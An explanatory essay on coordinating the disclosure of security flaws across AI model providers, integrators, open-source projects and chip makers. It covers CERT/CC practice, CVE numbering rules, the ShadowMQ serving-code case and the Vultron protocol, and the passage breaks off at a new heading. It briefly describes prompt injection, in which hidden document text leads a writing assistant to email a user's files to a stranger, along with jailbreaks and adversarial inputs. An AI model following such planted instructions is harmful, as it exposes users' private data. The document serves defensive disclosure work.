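# Coordinating the disclosure of AI flaws across model providers, integrators and hardware makers

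## How vulnerability disclosure works and who makes up an AI supply chain

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) means telling the people who can fix a security weakness about it privately first, and telling the public later, usually on an agreed date. Software companies and security researchers have worked roughly this way for decades. CVD is harder for products that use artificial intelligence, because they usually combine a model from one company, software from several others and chips from yet another, so one weakness can concern many firms.

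In a hypothetical case, a researcher testing the writing assistant in an office program discovers that a malformed network message makes the server behind it run any command the sender likes. The faulty code is in a model-serving library, the software that loads a trained model onto graphics chips and passes users' requests to it. A few volunteers maintain the library and distribute it for free. The maker of the office program runs it, and the company that trained the model runs a copy that its engineers have altered for their own chatbot. A cloud host also offers the library to customers as a ready-made option.

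The researcher must decide whom to tell. The office company is the natural choice because the weakness was found in its product, but it did not write the code. The volunteers who wrote the code can fix it, but they have no list of who runs it, and their fix may not work on the model company's altered copy. The cloud host could protect many customers in an afternoon if someone told it what to look for. The researcher could write to all four, but each message is another chance for an attacker to learn of the weakness before a fix exists.

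### The steps from discovery to deployment

*The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) is a standard description of the process. It comes from CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has handled vulnerability reports since 1988. The guide treats coordinated disclosure as a loop in which everyone who knows about the vulnerability keeps asking what to do with the knowledge and who else needs it, until no further action is needed and nobody else needs to know.

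Disclosure starts when a finder, which can be a person, company or AI system, discovers a vulnerability. The finder first decides whether to act, and CERT/CC accepts that doing nothing is reasonable in many situations. A finder who decides to act sends the vendor a report with enough detail to reproduce the problem. The vendor acknowledges the report, confirms that the claim is true and prioritizes the problem against its engineers' other work.

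The vendor then develops a patch and tells the finder how long that will take. The two sides negotiate a date, and the finder agrees to publish on the day the patch is released. If a full repair is not yet possible, the vendor may offer a mitigation, a measure that reduces the danger without removing it, such as closing a network port. The finder may test the patch before its release. Towards the end of this period, both sides draft advisories, which tell users what is wrong and what to do about it, and show each other the drafts. The vendor or another authorised body assigns a CVE identifier, the public number that all parties use to refer to the vulnerability. The vendor may also share the patch privately with downstream firms, which use its component or build on it, before releasing it publicly. On the agreed day, the vendor releases the patch and both sides publish their advisories. The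 CVE record usually follows quickly, and the US National Vulnerability Database then adds an entry with further details such as a severity score.

The earlier steps protect nobody until the fix is deployed, which is the last step. CERT/CC distinguishes a product, the software as its vendor releases it, from an instance, one running copy of that software. CVD produces a fix for the product, but each instance stays vulnerable until whoever runs it installs that fix. A badly configured instance can be vulnerable even if the product is not. The invented library is one product with perhaps fifty thousand instances, and the volunteers who publish the patch don't control any of them.

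A small project also needs to prepare before the first report arrives. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* advises maintainers to set up a channel for incoming reports, a private place to develop patches, a contact at a body that assigns CVE identifiers, and an embargo list of parties to notify before public disclosure. A volunteer team that has never had a serious report may well have none of these.

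### Why there is an embargo, and what a coordinator does

The embargo is the agreed period in which those who know of a flaw keep it private. It exists because a public warning without a remedy helps attackers and leaves users with no fix to apply. But during the embargo, users who could switch the writing assistant off for a month do not know that they should, and somebody else may find the same flaw. CERT/CC warns that a leak becomes more likely as more parties join and as the embargo lengthens, and it considers evidence of ongoing attacks a strong reason to publish sooner.

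A coordinator is a third party, such as CERT/CC, that contacts vendors and manages the dates on the finder's behalf. CERT/CC offers help when the finder is new to the process, when a vendor does not answer, when the two sides dispute whether the vulnerability exists or how severe it is, and when several vendors seem to have the problem and the finder cannot tell which. The serving library is an example of the last case. A coordinator also reduces the number of lines of communication. If every party deals directly with every other, *n* parties need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 lines, which is 10 for five parties and 190 for twenty. With a coordinator in the middle, each party needs one.

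The coordinator's work is still not easy or fair. CERT/CC reports from experience that in multi-party disclosure, where several vendors must act on the same vulnerability, a coordinator is almost bound either to miss some downstream vendor or to keep vendors with finished patches waiting for slower ones. It considers the difficulty to be mostly in getting people with different motives and schedules to act together. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, has written guidelines for such cases.

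### Who assigns CVE identifiers

The CVE Program authorises organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) to number vulnerabilities. They include software and hardware suppliers, open-source foundations, national response teams, researchers and companies that run bug-bounty schemes. Each CNA covers a defined scope, often its own products. Bodies known as Roots oversee groups of CNAs, and a few CNAs of last resort handle vulnerabilities that no other CNA covers. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, serves as the programme's secretariat, as a top-level Root and as a CNA of last resort. The CVE Program has also made ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, a Root under MITRE.

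The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, give the CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the supplier of the vulnerable product, the right of first refusal to assign a CVE number. If the vulnerability is already public and this CNA declines or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a Root must decide for itself whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, have another CNA assign a number within a further 72 hours. No such deadline applies while the vulnerability is private. A requester who is told that no vulnerability exists must go through a dispute procedure.

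Under the CVE Program's rules, a supplier CNA that learns of a vulnerability in a component it takes from another firm or project must notify that upstream supplier and let it assign the CVE number, provided the upstream supplier is also a CNA. If it is not, the supplier CNA should still make a good-faith effort to notify it. In the invented case, the cloud host, supposing it is a CNA, must notify the volunteers if they are also a CNA and should try to if they are not. The notification rules do not require the volunteers to warn the cloud host, the office company or the model company before publication. The CVE Program requires no particular disclosure policy, so whether downstream firms hear early depends on the policy the supplier, finder or coordinator follows.

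### The layers of an AI product

*Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project at the standards body OASIS, divides the supply chain into data, models, applications and infrastructure. A finer division is more useful for disclosure, because "infrastructure" covers firms with very different powers. Training data matters at the model-weights layer (weights are the numbers a model learns in training), while the documents a model consults when answering matter at the application layer.

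| Layer | Who supplies it | What that party can see | What that party can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and drivers | Chip makers | Hardware designs, driver code | Drivers and firmware; the silicon itself only in later chips |
| Computing libraries | Chip makers, open-source projects | Source code, bug reports | The library, through releases that others must adopt |
| Serving software | Open-source projects, chip makers, model companies | Source code, but seldom a full list of users | The code and its default settings |
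| Model weights | Model providers | Training data, test results; little of how others use downloaded copies | The next version, through further training |
| Hosting | Cloud companies, or the model provider itself | Servers, network traffic, the software versions that it manages | Managed servers, network rules, isolation between customers |
| Application | Integrators, such as the office-software maker | Its own prompts, filters, permissions and logs | What the model may read and do; which model the product uses |
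| Use | The organisation that runs or buys the product | Its own settings, accounts and documents | Settings and access rights; whether to use the feature at all |

One company often appears in several rows. NVIDIA, for example, makes chips, drivers and serving software. A model provider that runs its own model as a service controls both the weights and the servers, so it can change them for every customer at once. In CERT/CC's experience, providers of online services can usually get a fix to most customers quickly. If the provider also publishes its weights for download, it can release a better version but cannot change the copies other people already have. Fixes at the bottom of the stack are slower still, as shown by the handling of LeftoverLocals, a data leak through the memory of graphics chips.

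The columns on what each party can see matter as much as those on what it can do. The volunteers know their code but not who uses it. The office company knows its users, but if the library came inside a larger package from the cloud host, the company may not know that its product contains it. A customer's security officer sees only a button that summarises documents. The Coalition for Secure AI makes a similar point about users, who encounter the model and everything around it as one system, and adds that the number of parties makes it hard to assign responsibility when something fails.

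Practitioners describe the same problem. The CVE Program (2026) held a forum on AI-enabled discovery on 30 July 2026, for which more than 700 people from 70 countries registered. At the forum, Aubrey Olandt of the software company Red Hat explained that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it difficult to match an upstream vulnerability to the products that contain it. Deana O'Meara of NVIDIA said that when many reports arrive, it is hard to find the right product or engineering team for each one, even within a single company. Finding the right recipient is harder still for an outside researcher dealing with four organisations.

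### One fix for many products, or many fixes

CERT/CC distinguishes vertical from horizontal supply chains, and a coordinator's workload depends heavily on the type. In a vertical case, many products contain the same faulty component. One supplier writes the fix, and every other vendor must add it to its own product and ship an update. Android phones were the classic example. A software library's developer fixed the code, Google added the fix to Android, the phone maker updated its own version of Android, and the network carrier tested and adapted that version before the phone's owner received it. Each extra step lowers the chance that the fix arrives in time, or at all.

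In a horizontal case, many vendors have each made their own version of the same mistake, so there is no single fix to pass along. The cause may be an unclear technical standard, or sample code from a tutorial that many programmers copied. CERT/CC once identified more than 23,000 Android apps with faulty checks on encrypted connections and dealt with thousands of vendors. In many of these apps, developers separately repeating the same errors contributed to the problem. CERT/CC still considers the 2002 vulnerabilities in SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment, the most complex case it has coordinated. Horizontal cases are rare, according to CERT/CC, and they often become vertical further down the supply chain, because each vendor that writes a fix has its own customers who must install it.

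AI serving software has already had a case with features of both. In 2024 Oligo Security, a security monitoring company, found that Meta's Llama Stack accepted Python objects over the network without checking who had sent them. The objects were in a format that can run code while the receiving program unpacks it. Meta issued a patch that October. Oligo's *ShadowMQ* documents nearly identical code in other projects. A file in SGLang, a widely used serving program, opened with a comment that it was adapted from vLLM, another such program, and Modular's Max Server borrowed from both. vLLM and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM dealt with the problem in May 2025, and Modular did so in June.

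The fixes had little in common. Meta changed the data format to JSON, vLLM made a newer engine the default, NVIDIA added a cryptographic check on messages, and Modular switched to the msgpack format. Each of the four products has its own CVE identifier. When Oligo wrote its account, SGLang had only incomplete fixes, and Sarathi-Serve, a Microsoft research project, had none.

The flaw reportedly spread as projects reused each other's code, which makes the case look vertical. But Meta's patch fixed only Meta's code, so each project had to be told about its own copy and write its own fix. Eight months passed between the first patch and the fourth, and during that time anyone who read Meta's patch could learn what to look for in the other projects. Oligo has a product to sell, and the report in The Hacker News (2025) drew on Oligo's findings, so it does not independently confirm where the code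 came from. The identifiers and patches, however, are public.

Assigning CVE identifiers in such a case is awkward too. Under the current CVE rules, products that are vulnerable because they share code get one identifier, while products that do not share it should get separate ones, as should products where the CNA is unsure. An adapted copy that differs from the original by a few edits and needs a different fix falls between shared and separate code. The hypothetical library would raise the same question. The office company and the cloud host face a vertical case and wait for the volunteers' patch, but the model company may have to write its own patch for its altered copy.

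### Flaw, vulnerability and incident

Everything so far has concerned vulnerabilities: weaknesses that let someone break a system's security, for example by reading data they should not see. An AI flaw is a wider thing, any condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows a breach of its safety, security or use policy. If a cleverly worded request gets the writing assistant to produce instructions for making a poison, that is an AI flaw, though no one has broken into anything. An incident is an event in which a flaw or failure has already caused harm, loss or a policy breach. (CERT/CC uses the word more broadly and counts attempted violations of a security policy as well.)

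A flaw is eligible for a CVE identifier only if it counts as a vulnerability, and people in the field draw that line in slightly different places. The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, and also, more loosely, as conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of a security policy. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) may not decide whether something qualifies solely on the ground that the technology is AI. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025), the programme's AI working group held that most issues arise in the applications of models, not in the models themselves. NVIDIA similarly argues that an identifier for an individual model is usually the wrong scope and that the vulnerabilities are in the surrounding frameworks and applications. NVIDIA has an interest in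 this view because it publishes models, but it also makes serving software and accepted an identifier for TensorRT-LLM.

This view works well for the serving library but less well for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document and the model follows them. Suppose the hidden text tells the writing assistant to email the user's files to a stranger. This breaches confidentiality, so it looks like a vulnerability. The office company could prevent it by withdrawing the assistant's permission to send email, which suggests that the weakness lies in the application. But the tendency to follow such instructions comes from the model, so the next integrator to use that model will have it too.

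CERT/CC faced an extreme version of this problem when it published a note on classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. Any classifier trained by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors, is vulnerable to inputs that an attacker has designed to be misclassified. The inventors of gradient descent did not deploy the affected products, and nobody has a list of the developers who did. CERT/CC concluded that its usual approach, in which a product's vendor is considered best suited to fix it, may not work for some AI problems.

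Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, sorted CVE records from 2021 to 2025 into those unrelated to AI, those in the AI supply chain and those involving adversarial AI. The library's faulty message handling fits the supply chain category, while prompt injection is closer to the adversarial one. The categories do not depend on who or what found the problem.

### Flaws in AI and flaws that AI finds

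AI systems can find vulnerabilities in software that contains no AI, such as a web server, a video player or an operating system. These are ordinary vulnerabilities, but they matter here because reports of them go to the same addresses and through the same CVE Program as reports of flaws in AI products, and the large number of reports is changing rules and deadlines that apply to both.

Epoch AI, a research group, found that June 2026 had more than 3.5 times as many high- and critical-severity CVE records as any month before April, when Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit vulnerabilities on its own. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026), the analyst Jerry Gamblin forecast 70,135 new records for 2026, up from 48,171 in 2025. Gamblin does not consider this a catastrophe.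 At the July forum, he argued that the CVE list is a naming system, that its growth partly reflects more organisations reporting, and that only a small share of records call for urgent action. This is a fair point about risk to users, but maintainers still have to read each report before they know whether it is urgent.

Figures from Anthropic (2026) suggest that finding vulnerabilities has become much easier than fixing them. By 2 November 2026, the company had listed 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities that its models had found in open-source software. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to 680 projects, with more than half of the findings sent without outside review, and knew of 629 patches, about one for every eight reports. The unpatched share is not a failure rate, because some reports were recent and some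 may be false alarms.

*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens Anthropic's disclosure deadlines. From 1 January 2027, vendors will have 30 days instead of 90 before Anthropic publishes a high- or critical-severity vulnerability, and 45 days for any other. Anthropic will also aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply, instead of 30. It argues that the old periods were based on the assumptions that people write fixes at human speed and that nobody else would soon find the same bug. Models now help to write fixes, and Anthropic reports seeing the same bugs rediscovered more often, though it gives no rate. It promises to negotiate other dates when a fix requires a change to a technical standard or when the software is hard to update, as in critical infrastructure.

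The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets terms for a six-month trial in which leading AI companies may assign identifiers to vulnerabilities they find in other people's software. A human must validate each finding, and the AI company may not assign an identifier if the software's supplier is itself a CNA. If the supplier is not a CNA, the AI company must tell the supplier that it can choose its own CNA. The AI company may assign and publish an identifier after 72 hours if no other CNA has done so.

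The volunteers behind the invented library would probably fall under that last provision. If one of Anthropic's models found the faulty message handling in February 2027, and a reviewer confirmed it and rated it critical, the volunteers would have 30 days unless they negotiated more. The cloud host, the office company and the model company would have whatever was left of those 30 days after somebody worked out that they used the library and decided to tell them.

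## The case for using the existing multi-vendor system

Supporters of the existing system want flaws in AI products to go through the same channels as any other security flaw. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, call this the outcome-oriented view, in which how a system failed matters less than whether somebody broke its security. In their example, an attacker leaks sensitive data by slipping a command into a database query (an SQL injection) or into text that a language model reads (a prompt injection). Either way, there is a vulnerability to report because private data has been exposed.

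On this view, the finder should write to the vendor's security team, bring in CERT/CC if the flaw affects several vendors, and get a CVE identifier. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, took much the same position in an August 2023 post. It argued that AI is software, that AI engineers must therefore adopt identifiers such as CVE, and that models belong in software bills of materials, which list what a product contains. MeriTalk reported that Christine Lai, CISA's AI security lead, and Jonathan Spring, a senior technical adviser, wrote the post.

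A finder who sees the writing assistant send a file to a stranger often cannot tell whether the model followed a hidden instruction or the server ran a malicious command. If AI flaws had their own reporting channel, the finder would have to diagnose the cause before knowing where to send the report. Scanners and patching rules also rely on CVE identifiers. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) explains that commercial scanners work out which software version a machine runs and then look up the CVE identifiers for that version. In practice, US federal rules on patching "known" vulnerabilities have applied to those in the National Vulnerability Database, which requires a CVE identifier for every entry. A public flaw without an identifier can therefore be missing from an administrator's list. *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML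 Systems* (Grotto and Dempsey, 2021) adds that using existing disclosure policies for AI would make the organisations that adopt AI more aware of its weaknesses.

Vendors' own policies give the view some support. Piao, Li and Woods studied 264 AI vendors and found that only 18% have a disclosure policy that mentions AI risks. Those policies most consistently accept flaws defined by a broken security goal (91% in scope), compared with 71% for prompt injection and 27% for jailbreaking, which means talking a model out of its safety rules. Because 82% of vendors have no specific rules for AI flaws, Piao and colleagues suggest that most seem to regard them as no different from other flaws. That reading is generous, because 36% of the vendors have no disclosure policy for any kind of flaw, and a company may leave AI out of its policy through neglect rather than conviction.

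### How CERT/CC handles a case with many vendors

People who find an AI flaw often tell only one vendor. Lauren McIlvenny leads AI security response at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which houses CERT/CC. She says in the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that someone who reports a problem in one model does not usually check whether other vendors and integrators share it. CERT/CC's analysts can check this. If a report warrants it, they contact the affected developers, vendors and integrators, and they can issue CVE identifiers and public notes. CERT/CC receives reports through VINCE, its online platform for such cases, which also accepts reports from FLARE-AI, a newer form for reporting AI flaws.

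CERT/CC's long-standing default is to publish a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the repair requires a change to a technical standard. Vendors once considered 45 days short, but Anthropic's new standard deadlines are all 45 days or shorter.

Vendors that share a disclosure date can disagree when one finishes its fix early. CERT/CC accepts both the faster vendor's objection that waiting for a competitor leaves its customers exposed and the slower vendor's objection that early release puts its own customers in more danger. It says there is no single right answer and advises the parties to keep talking, avoid surprising each other, and plan for a leak.

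It also reminds the faster vendor that there will be other cases. A vendor that repeatedly publishes early is likely to stop getting advance notice, and it may be the slower one next time. CERT/CC takes this reasoning from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who would betray each other in a single round can do better by cooperating over many.

The threat of exclusion works when a vendor expects to lose more from being excluded than it would gain by publishing early. Suppose that publishing early is worth *g* to a vendor, that it would lose *b* by missing the advance notice in one future case, and that after each case there is a probability *q* of another one that involves it. Its expected loss from exclusion is *qb* + *q*²*b* + *q*³*b* + …, which equals *qb*/(1 − *q*). If *g* is 2*b*, a vendor with *q* = 0.9 should wait because it expects to lose 9*b*, but a vendor with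 *q* = 0.5 should publish because it expects to lose only *b*. An old maker of network equipment is like the first vendor. An AI start-up that has never taken part in a coordinated case may well think it is like the second, so the threat is probably weaker in the AI industry than in the industries where CERT/CC learned to use it.

CERT/CC may withhold notification from a vendor it cannot trust to cooperate in a complicated case, because an early announcement would endanger users of every other vendor's products. CERT/CC calls this a difficult choice. The excluded vendor's customers, through no fault of their own, will have no patch on the day of publication.

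The parties still have to choose how to communicate. CERT/CC has usually talked to each vendor separately, which limits what any one of them can leak but can make the coordinator a bottleneck. For some larger cases it has instead used conference calls and private mailing lists. These are quicker, but CERT/CC finds that a group can have more trouble agreeing on what to do.

### The Vultron protocol

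Householder (2022), in *Designing Vultron*, turned CERT/CC's experience into a formal protocol for multi-party disclosure. The protocol is meant for the software tools that exchange messages about a case and for the people who use them. Householder treats the ordinary single-vendor case as multi-party disclosure with only one vendor, so a flaw that involves many firms is not an exception in the existing system.

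Each participant in Vultron keeps track of the report, the embargo and the case. Tracking the report is simple enough: the participant receives it, decides whether it is valid, accepts the work or defers it, and eventually closes it. The case depends on six events:

- **V**: the vendor becomes aware of the vulnerability
- **F**: a fix is ready
- **D**: users have deployed the fix
- **P**: the public becomes aware
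- **X**: an exploit, meaning working attack code, is public
- **A**: somebody observes attacks

A lowercase letter means the event has not happened yet, so every case begins as *vfdpxa*. If a vendor has a fix and nothing else has happened, the case is *VFdpxa*.

If the six events could occur in any combination, there would be 2⁶ = 64 possible states. But a vendor cannot have a fix for a flaw it does not know about, and nobody can deploy a fix that does not exist. V must therefore come before F, and F before D, so only four of the eight combinations of these three events are possible. Each of the four can occur with any of the eight combinations of P, X and A, which gives 4 × 8 = 32 possible states.

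The possible histories of a case are also limited. Six events can occur in 720 orders, of which 120 have V before F before D. *A State-Based Model for Multi-Party Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder and Spring, 2021), the source of this part of Vultron, reduces these to 70 with two assumptions. If the public learns of a flaw before the vendor does, the vendor learns of it next. If an exploit appears before the public knows of the flaw, the public learns of it next.

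An embargo has five states: none, proposed, active, revise and exited. A party proposes terms, and the embargo becomes active when the others accept them. If someone later asks for a different date, the embargo moves to "revise", and the old terms stay in force while the parties negotiate. The parties should end the embargo once the flaw or an exploit is public, or someone has observed attacks, because there is little left to keep secret. Participants are free to leave, and Householder offers no way to make them stay.

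### A case with two vendors

We can test the system on the model-serving library from the earlier example. The volunteers who maintain the library must write a patch, and the model company must write another for its altered copy. V, F and D are tracked separately for each of them, but P, X and A apply to the whole case, so there are 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 combined states. Here is one hypothetical sequence of events.

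| Day | What happens | Volunteers | Model company | Embargo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The finder reports the flaw to CERT/CC | *vfdpxa* | *vfdpxa* | None |
| 1 | CERT/CC tells the volunteers and proposes 45 days | *Vfdpxa* | *vfdpxa* | Proposed |
| 2 | The volunteers accept | *Vfdpxa* | *vfdpxa* | Active |
| 5 | CERT/CC tells the model company, which accepts the same terms | *Vfdpxa* | *Vfdpxa* | Active |
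| 18 | The volunteers finish their patch and ask to publish on day 20 | *VFdpxa* | *Vfdpxa* | Revise |
| 19 | Everyone settles on day 32 | *VFdpxa* | *Vfdpxa* | Active |
| 30 | The model company finishes its patch and installs it on its own servers | *VFdpxa* | *VFDpxa* | Active |
| 32 | Both publish | *VFdPxa* | *VFDPxa* | Exited |
| 40 | The library's users have installed the patch | *VFDPxa* | *VFDPxa* | Exited |

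The case could go wrong on day 18. The two copies share most of their code, so anyone who read the volunteers' patch on day 20 would know where to look in the model company's servers, ten days before the company had a fix. CERT/CC can explain this to the volunteers and remind them that they may need the same favour one day, but it cannot stop them from publishing.

Suppose instead that a stranger posts an exploit on day 25. The embargo ends, the volunteers release their finished patch at once, and the model company is in state *VfdPXa*: everyone knows about the flaw, working attack code is public, and the company has no fix. It has to block the dangerous messages or switch the server off. Vultron gives the parties a clear and useful signal to stop waiting, but it doesn't speed up the patch. Householder also acknowledges that managing an embargo does not by itself make vendors publish at the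 same moment, and lists synchronized publication and a directory of participants as future work. Such a directory would be especially useful for AI products, where much of the work is finding out who uses what.

### Telling skill from luck

A case can end well because the parties handled it well or because no attacker happened to be looking. Householder and Spring try to separate the two by comparing vendors' results with what chance alone would produce. They start from twelve pairs of events, each with a preferred order. Nine of the pairs come from the rule that V, F and D should each precede each of P, X and A. In the other three, the public should learn of the flaw before an exploit appears and before attacks begin, and an exploit should be public before attacks begin, since defenders can then at least study it.

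If an exploit appears after day 40 and attacks follow, the model company's history satisfies all twelve preferences. The volunteers' history satisfies eleven, because the public learned of the flaw before users had deployed the fix. Open-source maintainers can rarely do better, since they have to publish a patch before most users can install it.

For the baseline, Householder and Spring suppose that every event that could come next is equally likely. Take the preference for having a fix ready before the public knows. V must happen before P or X, because a public exploit makes the public aware, and the chance that V comes first of these is one in three. F must then come before P and X, which is again one in three. Pure luck would therefore produce the desired order in one case out of nine, or about 11%. The measure of skill is

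(observed rate − chance rate) / (1 − chance rate).

A vendor that has a fix ready before publication in 80 of 100 cases scores (0.80 − 0.11)/(1 − 0.11), or about 0.78. A score of 0 means the vendor does no better than chance, and 1 means it always has a fix ready before publication.

This measure improves on counting patches, but it depends heavily on the assumption that each possible next event is equally likely. AI models can now write exploits quickly, so an exploit may be much more likely than a fix to come next. If so, chance would produce the good order less than one time in nine, and the same record would reflect more skill than the formula indicates. The measure also ignores the time between events, so a fix ready an hour before publication counts as much as one ready a month before. Finally, the model treats deployment as a single event, although the library's fifty thousand running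 copies would get the patch at different times.

### What CERT/CC has learned from AI cases

The Software Engineering Institute set up an AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) to analyse AI threats and incidents and to lead research on mitigating vulnerabilities. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*, it began work in August 2023 and was fully operational by October. It concentrates on systems that defence and national security organisations use. It is structured like an ordinary computer security response team, with machine learning specialists alongside the network engineers and system administrators.

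At the RSA Conference in 2024, McIlvenny and Gregory Touhill described the team's lessons from roughly its first six months. The first was that "AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities". They had found weaknesses throughout AI systems, not only in the models, and considered existing security processes mature enough to build on. The threats they described included memory leaks from graphics chips, the kind of flaw LeftoverLocals made well known. But they also said that the complexity of AI systems makes it harder to sort reports and diagnose causes, and that tools for identifying vulnerabilities were not yet good enough. McIlvenny expected at least a fifth of the team's structure to change.

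CERT/CC's staff described their experience in a 2024 paper, *Lessons Learned in Coordinated Disclosure for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Systems*. Piao and colleagues cite it for the point that AI vulnerabilities often exploit probabilistic behaviour and fall outside the usual models of what an attacker can do, which makes them harder to classify, report and repair. The people who run the existing system therefore accept that it does not fit AI perfectly, but they think adapting it is better than starting again. They are judging their own institution, and the talk as Infosecurity Magazine reported it included no count of cases or of how they ended. The talk is good evidence of the team's views but weaker evidence that vendors fix AI flaws sooner when CERT/CC is involved.

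Government agencies have continued to develop the general system. CISA wrote *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) with the US National Security Agency and partner bodies in Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. The agencies tell suppliers to publish a disclosure policy, acknowledge reports within a set time, such as two to three business days, and promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith. They also say suppliers should not require blanket non-disclosure agreements or repair flaws silently. Each policy should give a time frame for disclosure, which can be fixed or a starting point for negotiation. Like CERT/CC, the agencies are wary of long embargoes.

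Some of this advice suits AI products well. The agencies want suppliers to look for other flaws of the same class after fixing one, which might have helped with the copied code in the ShadowMQ case. They also say that an outside coordinator can stand in for a supplier's own disclosure programme, and they recommend coordinators for complex cases with many parties. This would partly help with the 36% of AI vendors that have no policy, although the coordinator still needs someone at the company to read the message and write the patch. The guide has no separate procedure for AI, which is consistent with the view that AI needs none, but the agencies do not discuss whether it does.

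### Researchers who publish first

*Mind the Gap*, a 2024 position paper, makes the opposing case. It grants that cybersecurity has well-established ways of reporting vulnerabilities, but argues that AI security is increasingly disconnected from them. The most detailed account of this mismatch comes from CERT/CC, where Spring, Householder and colleagues asked what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers, and traced the consequences from discovery to response.

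Spring and colleagues saw no difficulty with programming errors in AI software, such as a memory error in the TensorFlow library, because the CVE system already handled these. They did see difficulties with flaws in learning methods and trained models. Academics who study attacks on machine learning had published more than 1,900 papers since 2014 under what Spring and colleagues call a "zero notification paradigm", meaning that they publish without warning anyone who makes or uses the affected system. If they published a new attack on a widely used product this way, CERT/CC would have no disclosure left to coordinate. Spring and colleagues were almost certain that these habits would conflict with those of security teams, but they did not predict which group would change its practices.

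Their main example was the weakness in classifiers trained by gradient descent, which CERT/CC had described in a public note. They scored its severity at 10.0, the maximum, even with the effect on confidentiality set to none. The score was so high because the scoring method is based on a reasonable worst case, which is very bad for a learning method that might be used in a car. There was also no known fix, so an organisation whose policy requires it to fix every numbered vulnerability promptly would be in breach for as long as it used the technology. Under the written rules, there was a stronger case for assigning an identifier, but several of CERT/CC's analysts preferred to list the problem as a general type of weakness, and the group did not settle the matter.

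An identifier for a particular trained model worked somewhat better. Other researchers had designed a T-shirt pattern that stopped two popular image-recognition models from detecting the person wearing it. When the model and the attack are both known, a security team can give specific advice, such as using infrared cameras, which a printed shirt does not easily fool. But at the time, an attacker who knew a model's defences could always defeat them, so every model would have had an open CVE record on release. Spring and colleagues worried that researchers might see such a record as a criticism of their work and stop sharing models.

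Spring and colleagues answered their own objection by arguing that communities can change. Medical device makers had also been unfamiliar with vulnerability disclosure, and they learned it over several years with help from regulators and an industry group for sharing security information. Spring evidently remained hopeful, since the post in which CISA told AI engineers to adopt CVE identifiers appeared three years later. The scoring problem has also eased a little. Spring and colleagues had recommended a different method, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, which helps each organisation decide what to do instead of producing one worst-case number for everyone. CISA now uses it and recommends it to suppliers.

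Vendors, like academics, have handled disclosure poorly. Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson warned vendors in advance that invisible characters in a text could disrupt commercial language-processing models. According to Piao and colleagues, the two researchers received little response, and most of the model providers did not implement fixes at the time. Researchers who have that experience may reasonably decide not to warn vendors next time.

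The objection that some flaws have no known fix is harder to answer, because users may be as exposed after 45 days of secrecy as they were at the start. Vendors can sometimes use the time to mitigate the flaw, as when the office company removes the writing assistant's permission to send email. This may be the best the existing system can offer for prompt injection. An embargo does not help with a weakness in gradient descent that has been public for years.

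### More reports than the system can handle

The other objection is that the existing system lacks capacity. The CVE Program and the National Vulnerability Database already had problems before AI models began finding vulnerabilities in large numbers. In February 2024 NIST, the US standards agency that runs the database, largely stopped adding severity scores and product details to new records, and a backlog of thousands built up. In April 2025 MITRE warned that its federal contract to run the CVE Program was about to expire, and CISA extended it at the last moment. The surge in new records followed in 2026.

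Delays matter because much else depends on the records. CISA describes them as a prerequisite for the US government's own response to vulnerabilities. Scanners miss a flaw if its number comes late, and late product details may leave an administrator unaware that the flaw affects software the organisation runs.

Supporters of the existing system can answer that AI flaws are only a small part of its load. In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report by the security company Trend Micro, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues count 2,130 AI-related CVE records in 2025, a third more than the year before and about 4% of all records published that year. The count depends heavily on the definition. Fluency Security (2025), another security vendor, confirmed only thirteen for the part of 2025 it covered and complained that some companies apply the label too freely. Even by Trend Micro's count, moving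 every AI flaw to a separate scheme would remove only that 4%. The surge in reports comes mainly from AI models that find flaws in ordinary software, and those reports would stay in the existing system.

To handle the volume of vulnerabilities, CISA (2026) issued a directive in June that requires federal agencies to fix high-risk ones quickly and lets them defer the rest. In its guide for suppliers, CISA also asks them to add the severity score and type of weakness to the CVE record themselves, which leaves less for NIST's analysts to add. Both measures are sensible whether or not the flaw involves AI.

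Software can assign a number to a flaw in seconds, but it does less for coordinators. Somebody at CERT/CC still has to work out which vendors share the flaw, find a person at each one, and persuade the fastest vendors to wait for the rest. If one in twenty of the 5,087 findings that Anthropic had reported by November 2026 needed this coordination, that one finder would have produced about 250 multi-party cases. Householder designed Vultron partly so that software could take over some of the messages and record-keeping. The 2022 version (0.4.0) was still a proposal, and Vultron's usefulness depends on how many vendors adopt it.

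## What industrial control practice adds

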